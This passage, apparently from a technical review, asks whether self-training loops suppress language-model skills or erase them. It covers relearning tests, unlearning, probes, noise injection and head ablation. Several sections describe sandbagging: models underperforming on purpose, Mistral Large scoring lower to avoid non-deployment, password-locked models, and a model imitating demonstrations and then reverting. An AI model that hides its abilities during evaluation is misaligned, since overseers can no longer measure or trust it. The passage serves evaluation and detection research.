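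Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that relearning time has no reliable baseline of its own. If a model recovers after 50 updates, that number alone doesn't show whether the information was hidden or gone. It is essential to compare it with the relearning time of a control model that never learned the skill. The control has to match the model under test in everything except the missing skill. Otherwise the tested model could relearn faster just because the names, words or question formats are familiar.

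Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these causes by teaching invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. One fact was that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Zhou compared three training histories:

- In the learned history, the model read the correct fact.
- In the control history, it read about Myrorak's registry code and learned that zoridium was the element of something else. It saw the name and the answer equally often, but never together.
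- In the wrong-answer history, it read that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Zhou rotated the facts through the histories in different runs, so that no history could benefit from having easier facts. Zhou then trained every model on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made the models partly forget the old ones. Finally, Zhou retrained the models on 192 of the original facts, one at a time, and measured how quickly the correct answer gained probability over seven plausible alternatives.

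The models learned facts faster if they had known them before. Averaged over checks during the first 16 updates, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 0.177 nats more in the learned history than in the control history, so its odds grew by about an extra 19%. The difference was clearly above zero with all three random seeds. In a second experiment with all three histories, the wrong-answer history had no advantage over the control (−0.002 nats), so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element does not seem to explain the faster relearning. Such practice might still have helped a little, because the memory of queltrium could have interfered with learning zoridium and hidden the benefit.

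The effect was small in practical terms. The model needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates to learn a new fact to 90% probability, and about 0.69 fewer updates (18%) for a fact it had learned before.

Forgetting was also incomplete. When retraining began, the learned facts were still ahead of the control facts by about 0.4 nats. Zhou measured each fact's gain from its own starting point, and the savings stayed positive after two statistical adjustments for the head start. An attempt to force deeper forgetting closed the gap between learned and control facts, but only by damaging the model so badly that its predictions became useless. The experiment shows savings for partly forgotten facts in one small model. The savings might be smaller or absent for facts that have completely disappeared from the model's answers.

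Plantinga, Moore and colleagues studied a more complete loss in *Lost but not erased* (2026). To imitate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language, they trained speech-recognition models on one language and then abruptly switched to another. They trained one model on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. Its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, almost the same as when shuffled input replaced the audio (25.4%).

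They then trained the model on German again. It reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than a model that had only ever learned French. Learning any two languages might make a third easier, so they also tested a model that had learned English before French. The model that had learned German first needed 12.8% fewer updates than that one, so most of the benefit came from its earlier experience of German.

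When Plantinga and colleagues swapped layers between the German-to-French and French-only models, swapping the earliest layers reduced the relearning advantage the most. Those layers handle basic sound patterns, before the network identifies individual speech sounds. The model had therefore kept something useful for learning German, but much less than the ability to recognise it. A post-loop model that needs 86% as much training as a model that never learned the skill has also kept something from its earlier training, but that is weak evidence that it still has the skill. The evidence is much stronger when one or two examples restore nearly full performance and barely help the control.

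### Training on some facts and testing on others

The biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues tested a model on facts that were not in its recovery training. Deeb and Roger had already used the same idea in a general test for unlearning, or deliberately training a model to forget something.

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the weights would look the same whichever year had been correct, apart from random variation in training. That is, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer would be zero. Nobody can measure that directly in a large network, so they estimate it with a retraining test.

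1. Collect facts that the model knew and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
4. Retrain the model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

If accuracy on V returns, the model must have kept those facts, because T could not have taught them. A model that never knew either set should stay at chance on V after the same training, and experimenters have to check this. As with the biographies, the facts are independent, so a large training set is safe. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing.

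They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated MMLU subjects and questions about hazardous science. When unlearning had not done much damage to other knowledge, retraining brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of the original model's level. They gave the original model the same retraining before this comparison, as the three-model design requires.

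Their recovery rate divides one final accuracy by the other without subtracting a starting score, so it gives higher values than the recovery fraction. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses (25%) has a recovery rate of 31%, and a recovery rate of 88% means regaining about 83% of the accuracy above chance. That is still strong evidence that most of the information survived.

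The test also answers an objection to treating fast relearning as evidence that a model kept the information. A reader commenting on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger's post about the paper, imagines removing everything a model knows about Harry Potter. After being taught a few facts about the books, the model might infer many others from the rest of its knowledge, and so relearn quickly even though the information had gone. This can't happen if the facts in V are independent of those in T, because a model can't infer an arbitrary date from other facts.

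Skills such as algebra can't be divided this way, and Deeb and Roger removed skill-testing questions from their hazardous-science set. But many skills depend on arbitrary facts, which a tester can examine separately. If a model has stopped writing Portuguese, the tester could retrain it on some Portuguese words and then test it on others that neither a Spanish speaker nor a beginner could guess. Correct answers would show that the vocabulary survived, but the grammar would need its own test.

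*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) used a test based on this one to evaluate a new way of erasing concepts such as Harry Potter or the Second World War. The method edits the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the network, as well as deeper layers. After erasure, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the concept and asked it multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gives 25%. Llama 3.1 8B recovered to 35% accuracy after the new method, compared with 70% to 76% after earlier ones.

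Paragraphs about a concept can contain answers to questions about it, so a high score on this version of the test may be partly due to re-teaching. The low score of 35% is easier to interpret because any help from the paragraphs would have raised it. It suggests that little accessible knowledge remained.

### Matching the sentence form

The wording of the retraining data can matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and then unlearned the facts about ten of them. The paper compared how well two training sets, neither of which contained the test questions, brought back the ten authors' names.

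One set of questions asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test questions. Training on the second set consistently recovered more of the missing names. With one unlearning method, the first set recovered none even after many updates, while the second recovered names after only a few.

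The names in the second set belonged to authors the model had never unlearned, so this training could not have taught it the missing names. It seems to have restored the model's habit of answering that form of question. Yoon and colleagues found that training on such sentences moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the missing answers.

A tester should therefore retrain the model on questions that have the same form as the test questions but different content. Retraining on encyclopaedia paragraphs and then testing with short questions could miss knowledge that retraining on similarly worded questions would have revealed.

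Yoon and colleagues also found a fault in an earlier benchmark, in which closely related text had revived unlearned knowledge best. The benchmark trained on each dataset for one full pass, so larger datasets received more updates. When they gave every dataset the same number of updates and recorded the best score during training, related text lost most of its advantage. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. A tester who takes the best score during training has to do so for all three models.

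### Counting the information in the training examples

Savings and recovery fractions each depend on a chosen target or stopping point. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the whole learning curve to estimate how much useful information a model absorbed from its training examples. This amount should be very small if the model already had the skill.

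The measure starts from the model's loss on an example, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the correct answer had a probability of 13.5%, the loss is 2.0 nats, and if it had a probability of 67%, the loss is 0.4 nats.

A loss is also the length of a message. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She can send the first answer in a code that gives shorter messages to answers the model considers more likely, so the message's length equals the loss. Both then train their copies on that answer and use the updated model for the next one. By the end, she has sent Σℓᵢ nats, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it.

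Some of that cost would remain even with the finished model, which still has an average loss of L on new test examples. For n examples, the remaining cost is nL. Subtracting it leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σℓᵢ − nL = Σ(ℓᵢ − L).

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.0 nats and finish at 0.4. The first has losses of 2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 on five examples, so its EDL is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 2.2 nats, or about 3.2 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over 40 examples and averages 0.8 nats above the final loss, so its EDL is 40 × 0.8 = 32 nats, or about 46 bits. Both models improved by the same amount, but the second took in about 15 times as much information.

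Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. When training brings out an existing skill, they expect EDL per example to fall steadily, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. When training teaches a new skill, it may rise at first. The table shows EDL per example for the two models when training stops after different numbers of examples. The values are calculated for a single pass through the data, assuming that test loss equals the loss on the next example. The last column adds a complication explained below.

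| Examples | Quick fall (nats per example) | Gradual fall | Gradual fall with a new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.04 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

One example can have a large effect without teaching much, because it can indicate which of the model's existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct. A model that can already add needs only one example to identify the number as the expected response.

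Donoway and colleagues warn that learning an answer format can look like recovering a skill. Suppose the second model also has to start each answer with a fixed phrase, which adds 3 nats to the loss on the first example and nothing afterwards. As the last column shows, EDL per example falls over the first ten examples, as it would for an existing skill, and only later rises. A tester who stopped after ten examples would mistake teaching for recovery. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer itself, or putting all answers into a standard form first.

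One check is to shuffle the answers among the questions. The model then has nothing general to learn, so its test loss shouldn't improve and EDL should be close to zero. If EDL is well above zero, the shuffled data still contains a pattern, such as one answer being more common than the rest.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out existing knowledge took orders of magnitude less information than teaching new abilities to a comparable level, and sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough. Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written in a different notation, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier teaching reduced that amount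 by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the learning curve from the pattern seen in teaching to the one seen in recovery, which supports a causal link between what a model already knows and how much information it needs.

Limiting the number of trainable parameters also limits how much a model can learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to teach most subjects, but it could be plenty to teach an answer format, and format may account for some of the gap.

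EDL depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so these must be the same for every model. It also depends on the order of the examples, so a tester should average over several orders. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning and has not yet been extended to reinforcement learning. A low EDL can also mean that the skill is easy to learn or that the model learned nothing, so the tester should report it with the improvement in score and calculate it for the never-learned control as well. If the control reaches the same score with an EDL of 3 bits, then 3 bits are enough to teach the skill, and the post-loop model's low EDL does not show that it kept the skill.

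### What a failed recovery supports

Sometimes, after the training, the post-loop model does no better than the never-learned control. This shows that one training method did not restore the skill, but concluding that the skill is gone requires further assumptions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out several of these assumptions for deliberate underperformance, and they apply just as well to accidental losses.

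The training examples have to include situations in which the model performs badly. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, five used for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task in the test set, training can't correct it. Similarly, a model that has stopped writing long proofs may still write short ones well, so training on short proofs could leave the problem uncorrected.

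The training also has to penalise the poor performance, and a judge that can't tell a good proof from a bad one will reward both. Human demonstrations may fail too, because a model's best way of doing a task can differ from a person's. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.

Training can penalise the right behaviour and still fail to change it, because some models resist fine-tuning. Roger's post describes protective methods that seemed to prevent a model from relearning dangerous information but failed when someone chose a better learning rate or used LoRA. Failing to recover information with only one training setting is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

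A model that deliberately underperforms could also imitate the demonstrations during training, then go back to giving poor results when it writes its own answers. Redwood Research suggests it might do this by recognising which text it wrote. A warning sign is a growing gap between how well the model predicts correct answers and how well it writes them. An honest model that makes an early mistake and then builds on it might have the same gap, so the gap shows that the test is incomplete, not that the model is sandbagging.

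Finally, the post-loop model has to be able to learn normally. If the loop damaged its ability to learn anything new, the model might fail to regain a skill that is still partly there. Training the pre-loop and post-loop models on the same unfamiliar task would reveal this problem.

A correction to Deeb and Roger's experiments shows how a failed recovery can be good evidence of loss. One of their datasets paired invented names with random birthdays, which the model learned through fine-tuning before unlearning them. The first version accidentally gave some names two different birthdays. After they fixed the error, retraining on some birthdays no longer brought back the others, although retraining still recovered facts in the three datasets drawn from pre-training. Roger concluded in a post that unlearning had apparently removed the birthdays from the weights.

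A reader of the post suggested instead that retraining on some birthdays might not recover the others even if they were still stored, because random birthdays have nothing in common. Deeb and Roger had already run an experiment that weakens this objection. They trained name-birthday pairs into one set of layers, then tried to unlearn them by changing only other layers, which left the original storage in place. In that experiment, retraining on some birthdays did recover the rest. The method could therefore recover birthdays that were still stored, so its failure in the main experiment is much stronger evidence that the birthdays there were gone.

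A tester can use this approach by hiding the same skill in a copy of the pre-loop model, for instance with a password, and applying the same recovery training to both models. If the training restores the skill in the locked copy but not in the post-loop model, the most likely explanation is that the loop destroyed the skill or made it harder to recover than the lock did. If the training fails on both, the tester has learned only that it was too weak.

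## Evidence from inside the network and the choice of checkpoint

The same recovery test can succeed early in a self-training loop and fail later, even if the model's default score is near zero both times. Training can change a model's output much faster than it degrades the internal structure behind the old behaviour. Measurements inside the network can distinguish these two changes, and some can test for a skill without the right prompt or any demonstrations.

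Most of these measurements use hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next as the model processes a text. Researchers also call a hidden state a representation because it represents what the network has computed so far.

### Fast suppression and slow decay

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, timed both changes in a transformer with 12.6 million parameters. They trained it on an artificial grammar in which each sentence starts as one symbol. That symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on through four levels, which produces 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. After a million training steps, they fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only three of the six. The new data contained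 no new rules, and nothing explicitly penalised the removed expansions.

They ran three tests on checkpoints throughout the fine-tuning:

- **Generation.** The model writes sentences, and a program works out which expansions it used. Before fine-tuning, it chose one of the removed expansions about half the time.
- **Similarity.** The researchers replace one permitted expansion in a sentence with a removed synonym and compare the final hidden states for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means the network still treats the expansions as synonyms.
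- **Use in context.** The last token follows from permitted expansions, but the rest of the sentence uses removed ones. The model has to interpret the removed expansions to predict the token well, but it doesn't have to write them.

Soon the model almost never wrote the removed expansions. But its similarity score stayed near 1, and its predictions in context close to the best possible, for orders of magnitude more updates. Then both got worse at about the same time.

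For a long stretch, the model could read the removed expansions but did not write them. When Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sentence from the original grammar, often containing removed expansions, it usually understood that half but completed the sentence with permitted expansions. For the same reason, a model might not imitate worked examples in a prompt even when it still understands the behaviour they demonstrate.

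### Steady pushes and random drift

The two speeds follow from how the training algorithm moves the weights. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at every update, however large or small the gradient is. If every update pushes a weight the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t updates. If the pushes are random, most of them cancel, and it moves only about η√t. The number of updates needed to move a distance D is therefore

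D/η for a steady push, and D²/η² for random pushes.

Every batch of training data favours the permitted expansions, so training steadily suppresses the removed ones. Training does not consistently damage or protect the hidden states for the removed expansions. Those hidden states decay because each batch is a random sample, and the resulting random changes to the weights accumulate. With a learning rate 10 times lower, suppression should take 10 times as many updates, and decay should take 100 times as many.

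Luo and colleagues checked this with three learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. The generation curves lined up when plotted against ηt, and the similarity curves when plotted against η²t. They then eliminated the steady push by excluding from the training loss any wrong token that was already very improbable. The removed expansions stopped getting rarer, but their hidden states decayed on the same schedule as before.

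Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the decay, or prevented it when the pull was strong enough, but did not change the initial suppression. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, could make the model lose the skill sooner.

Counting updates is therefore a poor way to compare two loops. If the same reasoning holds when the learning rate changes during training, a tester can add up the learning rates of all the updates to track suppression, and add up their squares to track decay. By these measures, 1,000 updates at 10⁻⁴ cause as much drift as 100,000 updates at 10⁻⁵, but a tenth as much steady movement.

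### When quick relearning disappears

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the 100th update. To test whether it still represented the meaning of French sentences, they compared its hidden states for those sentences with its hidden states for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of hidden states became much more alike only after about 100 updates, which suggests that the model was losing information about what the sentences meant. Those 100 updates contained about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the number in the original training.

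They then resumed bilingual training from several checkpoints. From update 100, French came back almost immediately. From update 1,000 onwards, relearning took nearly as long as it did for a model that had only ever learned English. The model wrote almost no French at either checkpoint, but a tester who measured savings would correctly conclude that the French was intact at update 100 and mostly gone at update 1,000.

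Slow relearning does not always mean the skill has decayed, though. In the grammar experiment, relearning slowed while the hidden states were still intact, because continued fine-tuning kept making the removed expansions less probable, which left more suppression to undo. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, so their savings were negative even though the network still represented them well. These relearning results come from a single run.

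An English–Turkish model behaved much like the English–French one, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the two languages being closely related. The evidence from larger models is weaker. When Luo and colleagues trained coding models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use one formatting style, suppression and decay could be told apart only in some cases.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Luo and colleagues left reinforcement learning, which many self-training loops use, to future work. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, suggest that reinforcement learning may damage the model's internals less. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer science questions and identified which attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) mattered for its answers.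 After two passes through the data, supervised fine-tuning had kept 59.0% of the heads the original model relied on, while reinforcement learning had kept 72.5%, up from 69.8% after one pass. Reinforcement learning kept more heads even though it changed the model's output probabilities more than supervised fine-tuning did.

These percentages are less informative than they sound, because the original model relied on 297 heads, about half of the total, and a random half of all heads would include about half of those. The heads were also the ones used for the science questions, not for an older skill that the training might have suppressed. The result makes it plausible that decay takes longer in a reinforcement learning loop, but it doesn't show how much longer.

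### How a skill can disappear and return

In the biography experiment by Palit and colleagues, recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered without any old data, and later eroded. They explain this sequence with a very small model of memory, in which each question is a key and each answer is a value that the network looks up.

1. Questions about different people have similar wording, so their keys have a lot in common.
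2. The answers for the new people all come from one half of the possible answers. Early in fine-tuning, nearly every update therefore pushes probability towards that half.
3. Because the keys overlap, this push also moves the hidden states for the old questions, all in the same direction.
4. A normalisation layer, which every transformer has, rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the shared part grows, the part that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks, and old answers from the other half lose out.
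5. The model then starts to learn which answer belongs to which new person. The large shared part now makes those answers harder to tell apart as well, so training reduces it, and many of the old facts become readable again.
6. Meanwhile, each new fact slightly disturbs the old facts whose keys happen to resemble its own. These small changes accumulate and cause the lasting erosion.

The shared push acts first because it is much stronger. In the simulations, half of each key was common to all facts, and there were 128 new facts. The shared push reached every hidden state with a weight of 1/2, while the correction specific to a new fact reached its own hidden state with a weight of 1/128.

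Each ingredient is necessary for a temporary collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, the pushes mostly cancelled out and the old facts faded slowly without a collapse. The collapse was permanent when Palit and colleagues removed the normalisation layer.

The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts that the model already knew while they trained it on new ones. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded, as before. Recall never recovered in runs that used real products and their manufacturers, even after the model had learned all the new facts. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name hints at its maker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose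 an answer and training never reduces it.

A self-training loop probably resembles the products more than the invented people. If a judge rewards short answers, they score better on every prompt, and nothing in training would reverse the shift that makes answers short. A skill suppressed this way might never return by itself, however long the loop ran.

Palit and colleagues restored most of the lost facts in both kinds of run by editing the weights. For each weight matrix in the transformer blocks, they subtracted the pretrained values from the current ones to get the total update. They used singular value decomposition to split this update into simple components ordered by size, then removed the largest. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

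A tester with both checkpoints can try the same edit on a self-trained model without prompt search or demonstrations. But the edit partly reverses the self-training loop, and reversing it completely would restore the pre-loop model, including the skill. Palit and colleagues addressed this by comparing edited and unedited models with the same accuracy on the new facts. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one, so the edit did more than reverse the training.

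Luo and colleagues found that hidden states stayed almost unchanged during suppression, while Palit and colleagues found that they changed a lot. These results are compatible because Luo and colleagues compared hidden states within one checkpoint, after subtracting their average, so their similarity score would not have detected a shift shared by all sentences.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a particular piece of information from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and uses the total to choose a label. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the network's.

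The main risk is that the probe itself learns the task. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by training their probe only on sentences with permitted expansions and testing it on removed ones. The probe had to name one of 24 symbols, so guessing would give about 4% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed near 100% long after the model had stopped writing the removed expansions, then fell as the hidden states decayed. A tester can copy this design by training the probe on material the loop left alone and testing it on material the loop suppressed.

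Probes also need a control network that never learned the skill. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studied image classifiers trained to forget one of ten kinds of object. With several forgetting methods, the classifiers labelled almost no pictures of that object correctly, but a probe trained on the original labels identified 70% to 83% of them. Another method reduced the probe's accuracy to 46.0%, close to its accuracy on a network retrained without that kind of object. So a probe could identify nearly half of the pictures even when the network had never learned the category, presumably from general features such as shape and texture.

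*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) used probes on image models trained on one task after another. Realigning the later hidden states with a linear mapping restored most of the accuracy on the first task, but some accuracy was still missing for all but one training method. With some methods, the recoverable accuracy fell slightly as training continued. As in the language experiments, most of the early loss was recoverable, but some was real decay.

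A successful probe still doesn't show that the model has a usable skill. Take the model that miscounted the ones in 11000111 after three rounds of majority voting. If its hidden state contains the eight digits, a linear probe can add them up and get 5. The probe would be doing the counting, which the model might no longer be able to do. Even if the model did compute the right total, its later layers might not use it. Writing an essay or a proof also requires the model to use the right information at hundreds of successive tokens, while a probe usually reads one label at one position.

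It is better evidence to show that the model itself uses the information. The test with removed expansions in context does this, because the model's predictions depend on whether it interprets them correctly. Researchers can also change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour returns, as Park and colleagues did when they got their image generators to draw small blue circles.

Some probes are designed to detect pretence instead of the skill. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers trained probes to distinguish a model playing an honest character from the same model playing a dishonest one, then applied them during ability tests. The probes gave clearly raised scores for one of the two models built to underperform but missed the other. Harmless habits, such as using double negatives and repeating the answer options, also raised the scores. One ordinary model looked suspicious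 until the researchers compared it with a larger and more varied set of conversations. If a loop suppressed a skill by accident, these probes would probably find nothing, because the model would not be pretending.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing where a skill is stored. They add small random numbers to a model's weights and measure its score again. Their premise was that noise should not substantially improve a model already performing at its full ability. If a model is underperforming, some random changes may disrupt whatever suppresses the skill before they damage the skill itself.

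They raised the noise level from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. The improvement ratio is the best score with noise divided by the score without it. The table gives some of their results.

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
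| Llama 3 8B, grade-school mathematics | Instructions | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, weapons-related knowledge | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek 7B, grade-school mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, grade-school mathematics | Incentive to do badly | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Mistral Large solved 66.6% of 30 arithmetic problems when given a note saying that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It had not been told to fail. Two of the noisy copies solved all 30 problems, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Tice and colleagues also tested a classifier that used only the improvement ratio, and it identified underperforming models with 96.2% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

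Part of any improvement ratio is luck, because the ratio uses the best score from about 500 noisy copies. Suppose a model gets 50% on 100 questions, and the noise changes which questions it gets right without improving its average score. If the copies' scores varied independently, the best of 500 would be about 65%, giving a ratio of 1.3. As with prompts, the tester should choose the noise setting on one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

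Later work undermined the premise. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise to ordinary models and found many random changes that improved their scores. These changes were more common in larger models, and those that helped with one task often hurt performance on others. Some of the gain came from better reasoning and some from better formatting. A follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), tried 300 random changes on each of 18 models, selected the best 20 for each and tested them on new grade-school mathematics problems. At least one change still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes did, so luck accounted for many of the apparent improvements.

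The gains may not depend on changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B went from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, when a group of selected noisy copies voted on the answer. That is an improvement ratio of 5.9 in a model that nobody had made to underperform. On MATH-500, adding a fixed random bias to the model's output scores, with the weights unchanged, raised OLMo 3 7B from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noisy weights. The paper attributes most of the gain to varied answers and voting, so the noise test may partly be a form of repeated sampling.

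The test has also done badly on models that hide skills more thoroughly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they performed normally. Those ratios would raise a score of 50% to 54.7% and 51.9%, respectively. Noise also improved the same models after the researchers unlocked them with the password. When Niyigaba and colleagues added noise to their two password-locked Mistral models, accuracy was under 16%, although prefilling had brought both above 50%. With noise, the circuit-broken versions had practically zero accuracy.

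Noise is still easy to try on short tests. The pre-loop checkpoint should go through the same sweep, because a gain in the self-trained model suggests a suppressed skill only if it is well beyond the checkpoint's gain. If noise fails to restore the skill, that is weak evidence that the skill is lost, particularly for long answers, because the noise may damage the skill as quickly as it breaks the suppression.

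### Switching off attention heads

Random noise affects the whole network. Niyigaba and colleagues instead tried to find the attention heads most involved in underperformance. They gave a model 400 multiple-choice questions under two prompts, without changing its weights. The first prompt asked for correct answers, and the second gave the model a reason to fail.

They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together from question to question, and linked the most closely related 25% of pairs. They then grouped heads that tended to work together when the model answered honestly. When the model underperformed, heads had fewer links within their own groups. This happened in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods, with drops of 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by up to 0.24 points, so the smallest drops are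 only slightly larger than the effect of rewording.

Next, they set the outputs of the heads that had lost the most links to zero at the last token of the prompt. In every combination, this recovered more of the hidden performance than zeroing randomly chosen heads did on average, even when the random heads came from the same layers or had similar numbers of links. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points, so the intervention did little general damage. In Llama 3.3 70B, combining the intervention with five worked examples raised MMLU accuracy from 20.0% to 47.1%.

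Switching off heads helped much less when training had built the underperformance into the weights, as a self-training loop would. On the password-locked and circuit-broken models, it added at most 1.4 points to what prompting achieved. Niyigaba and colleagues also trained small adjustments to the selected heads, which brought both password-locked models to about 52%. That was far better than noise, LoRA or full fine-tuning, but no better than switching off the heads and adding five worked examples, which reached 58.4% and 52.7%. The trained version also uses correct demonstrations, so it is a form of light fine-tuning and needs the same controls.

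The method also requires one prompt that makes the model perform well and another that makes it perform badly. A tester who already had the first prompt would have recovered the skill without intervening on the heads. Comparing the pre-loop and post-loop checkpoints might avoid this problem, but Niyigaba and colleagues kept the weights fixed and did not test it. They also make no causal claim about the link between the grouping of heads and underperformance.

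### Which checkpoints to test

A tester should run the recovery tests on several checkpoints along the loop, because suppression can come orders of magnitude earlier than decay. Testing only the last checkpoint can make it look as though the loop destroyed a skill at once, when it may have suppressed the skill early and eroded it much later.

The checkpoints should be close together at the start and further apart later, for example after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 updates. Luo and colleagues spaced theirs in a similar way. Saving only at the end of each round could miss the change in behaviour. The three rounds of self-training by Xu and colleagues took about 270 updates, or roughly 90 per round, and the bilingual model stopped writing French in fewer updates than that. The timings won't carry over directly, because the models, learning rates and methods differ, but the first round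 needs more than one checkpoint.

At each checkpoint, the tester measures the default score, then applies the recovery method to a fresh copy of the checkpoint and measures the recovered score. The recovery method, including the number of examples and the learning rate, has to stay the same across checkpoints. Otherwise, a change in the recovered score might come from the test instead of the self-training loop.

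Suppose the default score collapses by update 100, while the recovered score stays high until update 1,000 and then falls. The later damage can't have caused the earlier collapse, so suppression explains why the behaviour first disappeared, even if the final model has lost much of the skill. If the two scores fall together, early damage may be the cause, or the recovery method may be too weak to undo the suppression. Testing the method on a locked copy of the pre-loop model would help check whether it is too weak.

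Testing every checkpoint can take a lot of compute. A tester can start with the first, middle and last, then add more wherever the recovered score changes sharply. The default score is a less reliable guide because it can collapse and rise again between two checkpoints, as recall of the old biographies did.

If nobody saved the early checkpoints, the developer can rerun the beginning of the loop from the pre-loop model and save more often. Small differences in computation can make the new run diverge from the original even with the same seed, so the developer should check that the rerun reproduces the original fall in the default score before relying on it. The latest checkpoint with a high recovered score is also a good place to restart training if the developer wants the skill back, because it keeps as much as possible of what the loop improved before the skill began to decay.

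## What a recovered skill says about the model's goals

Suppose a recovery test gives the best possible result: a handful of examples restores the post-loop model's score, the never-learned control barely improves, and suppression appears in earlier checkpoints well before any decay. The model evidently had the skill all along. Concluding that the loop changed the model's aims requires two more inferences, that the model's disposition changed and that this change reflects a change in aims. Several explanations of the same recovery don't involve aims.

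### Four explanations of a full recovery

Suppose a model used to check its arithmetic before answering, stopped during a self-training loop, and started again after a little fine-tuning.

The loop may have changed only the format or style of the answers. Perhaps the model still checks its sums, but in a few symbols that the grader doesn't count. If so, people who read the default answers for content should find the checking before any recovery training. Under the other explanations, they won't find it, because the default answers really are worse.

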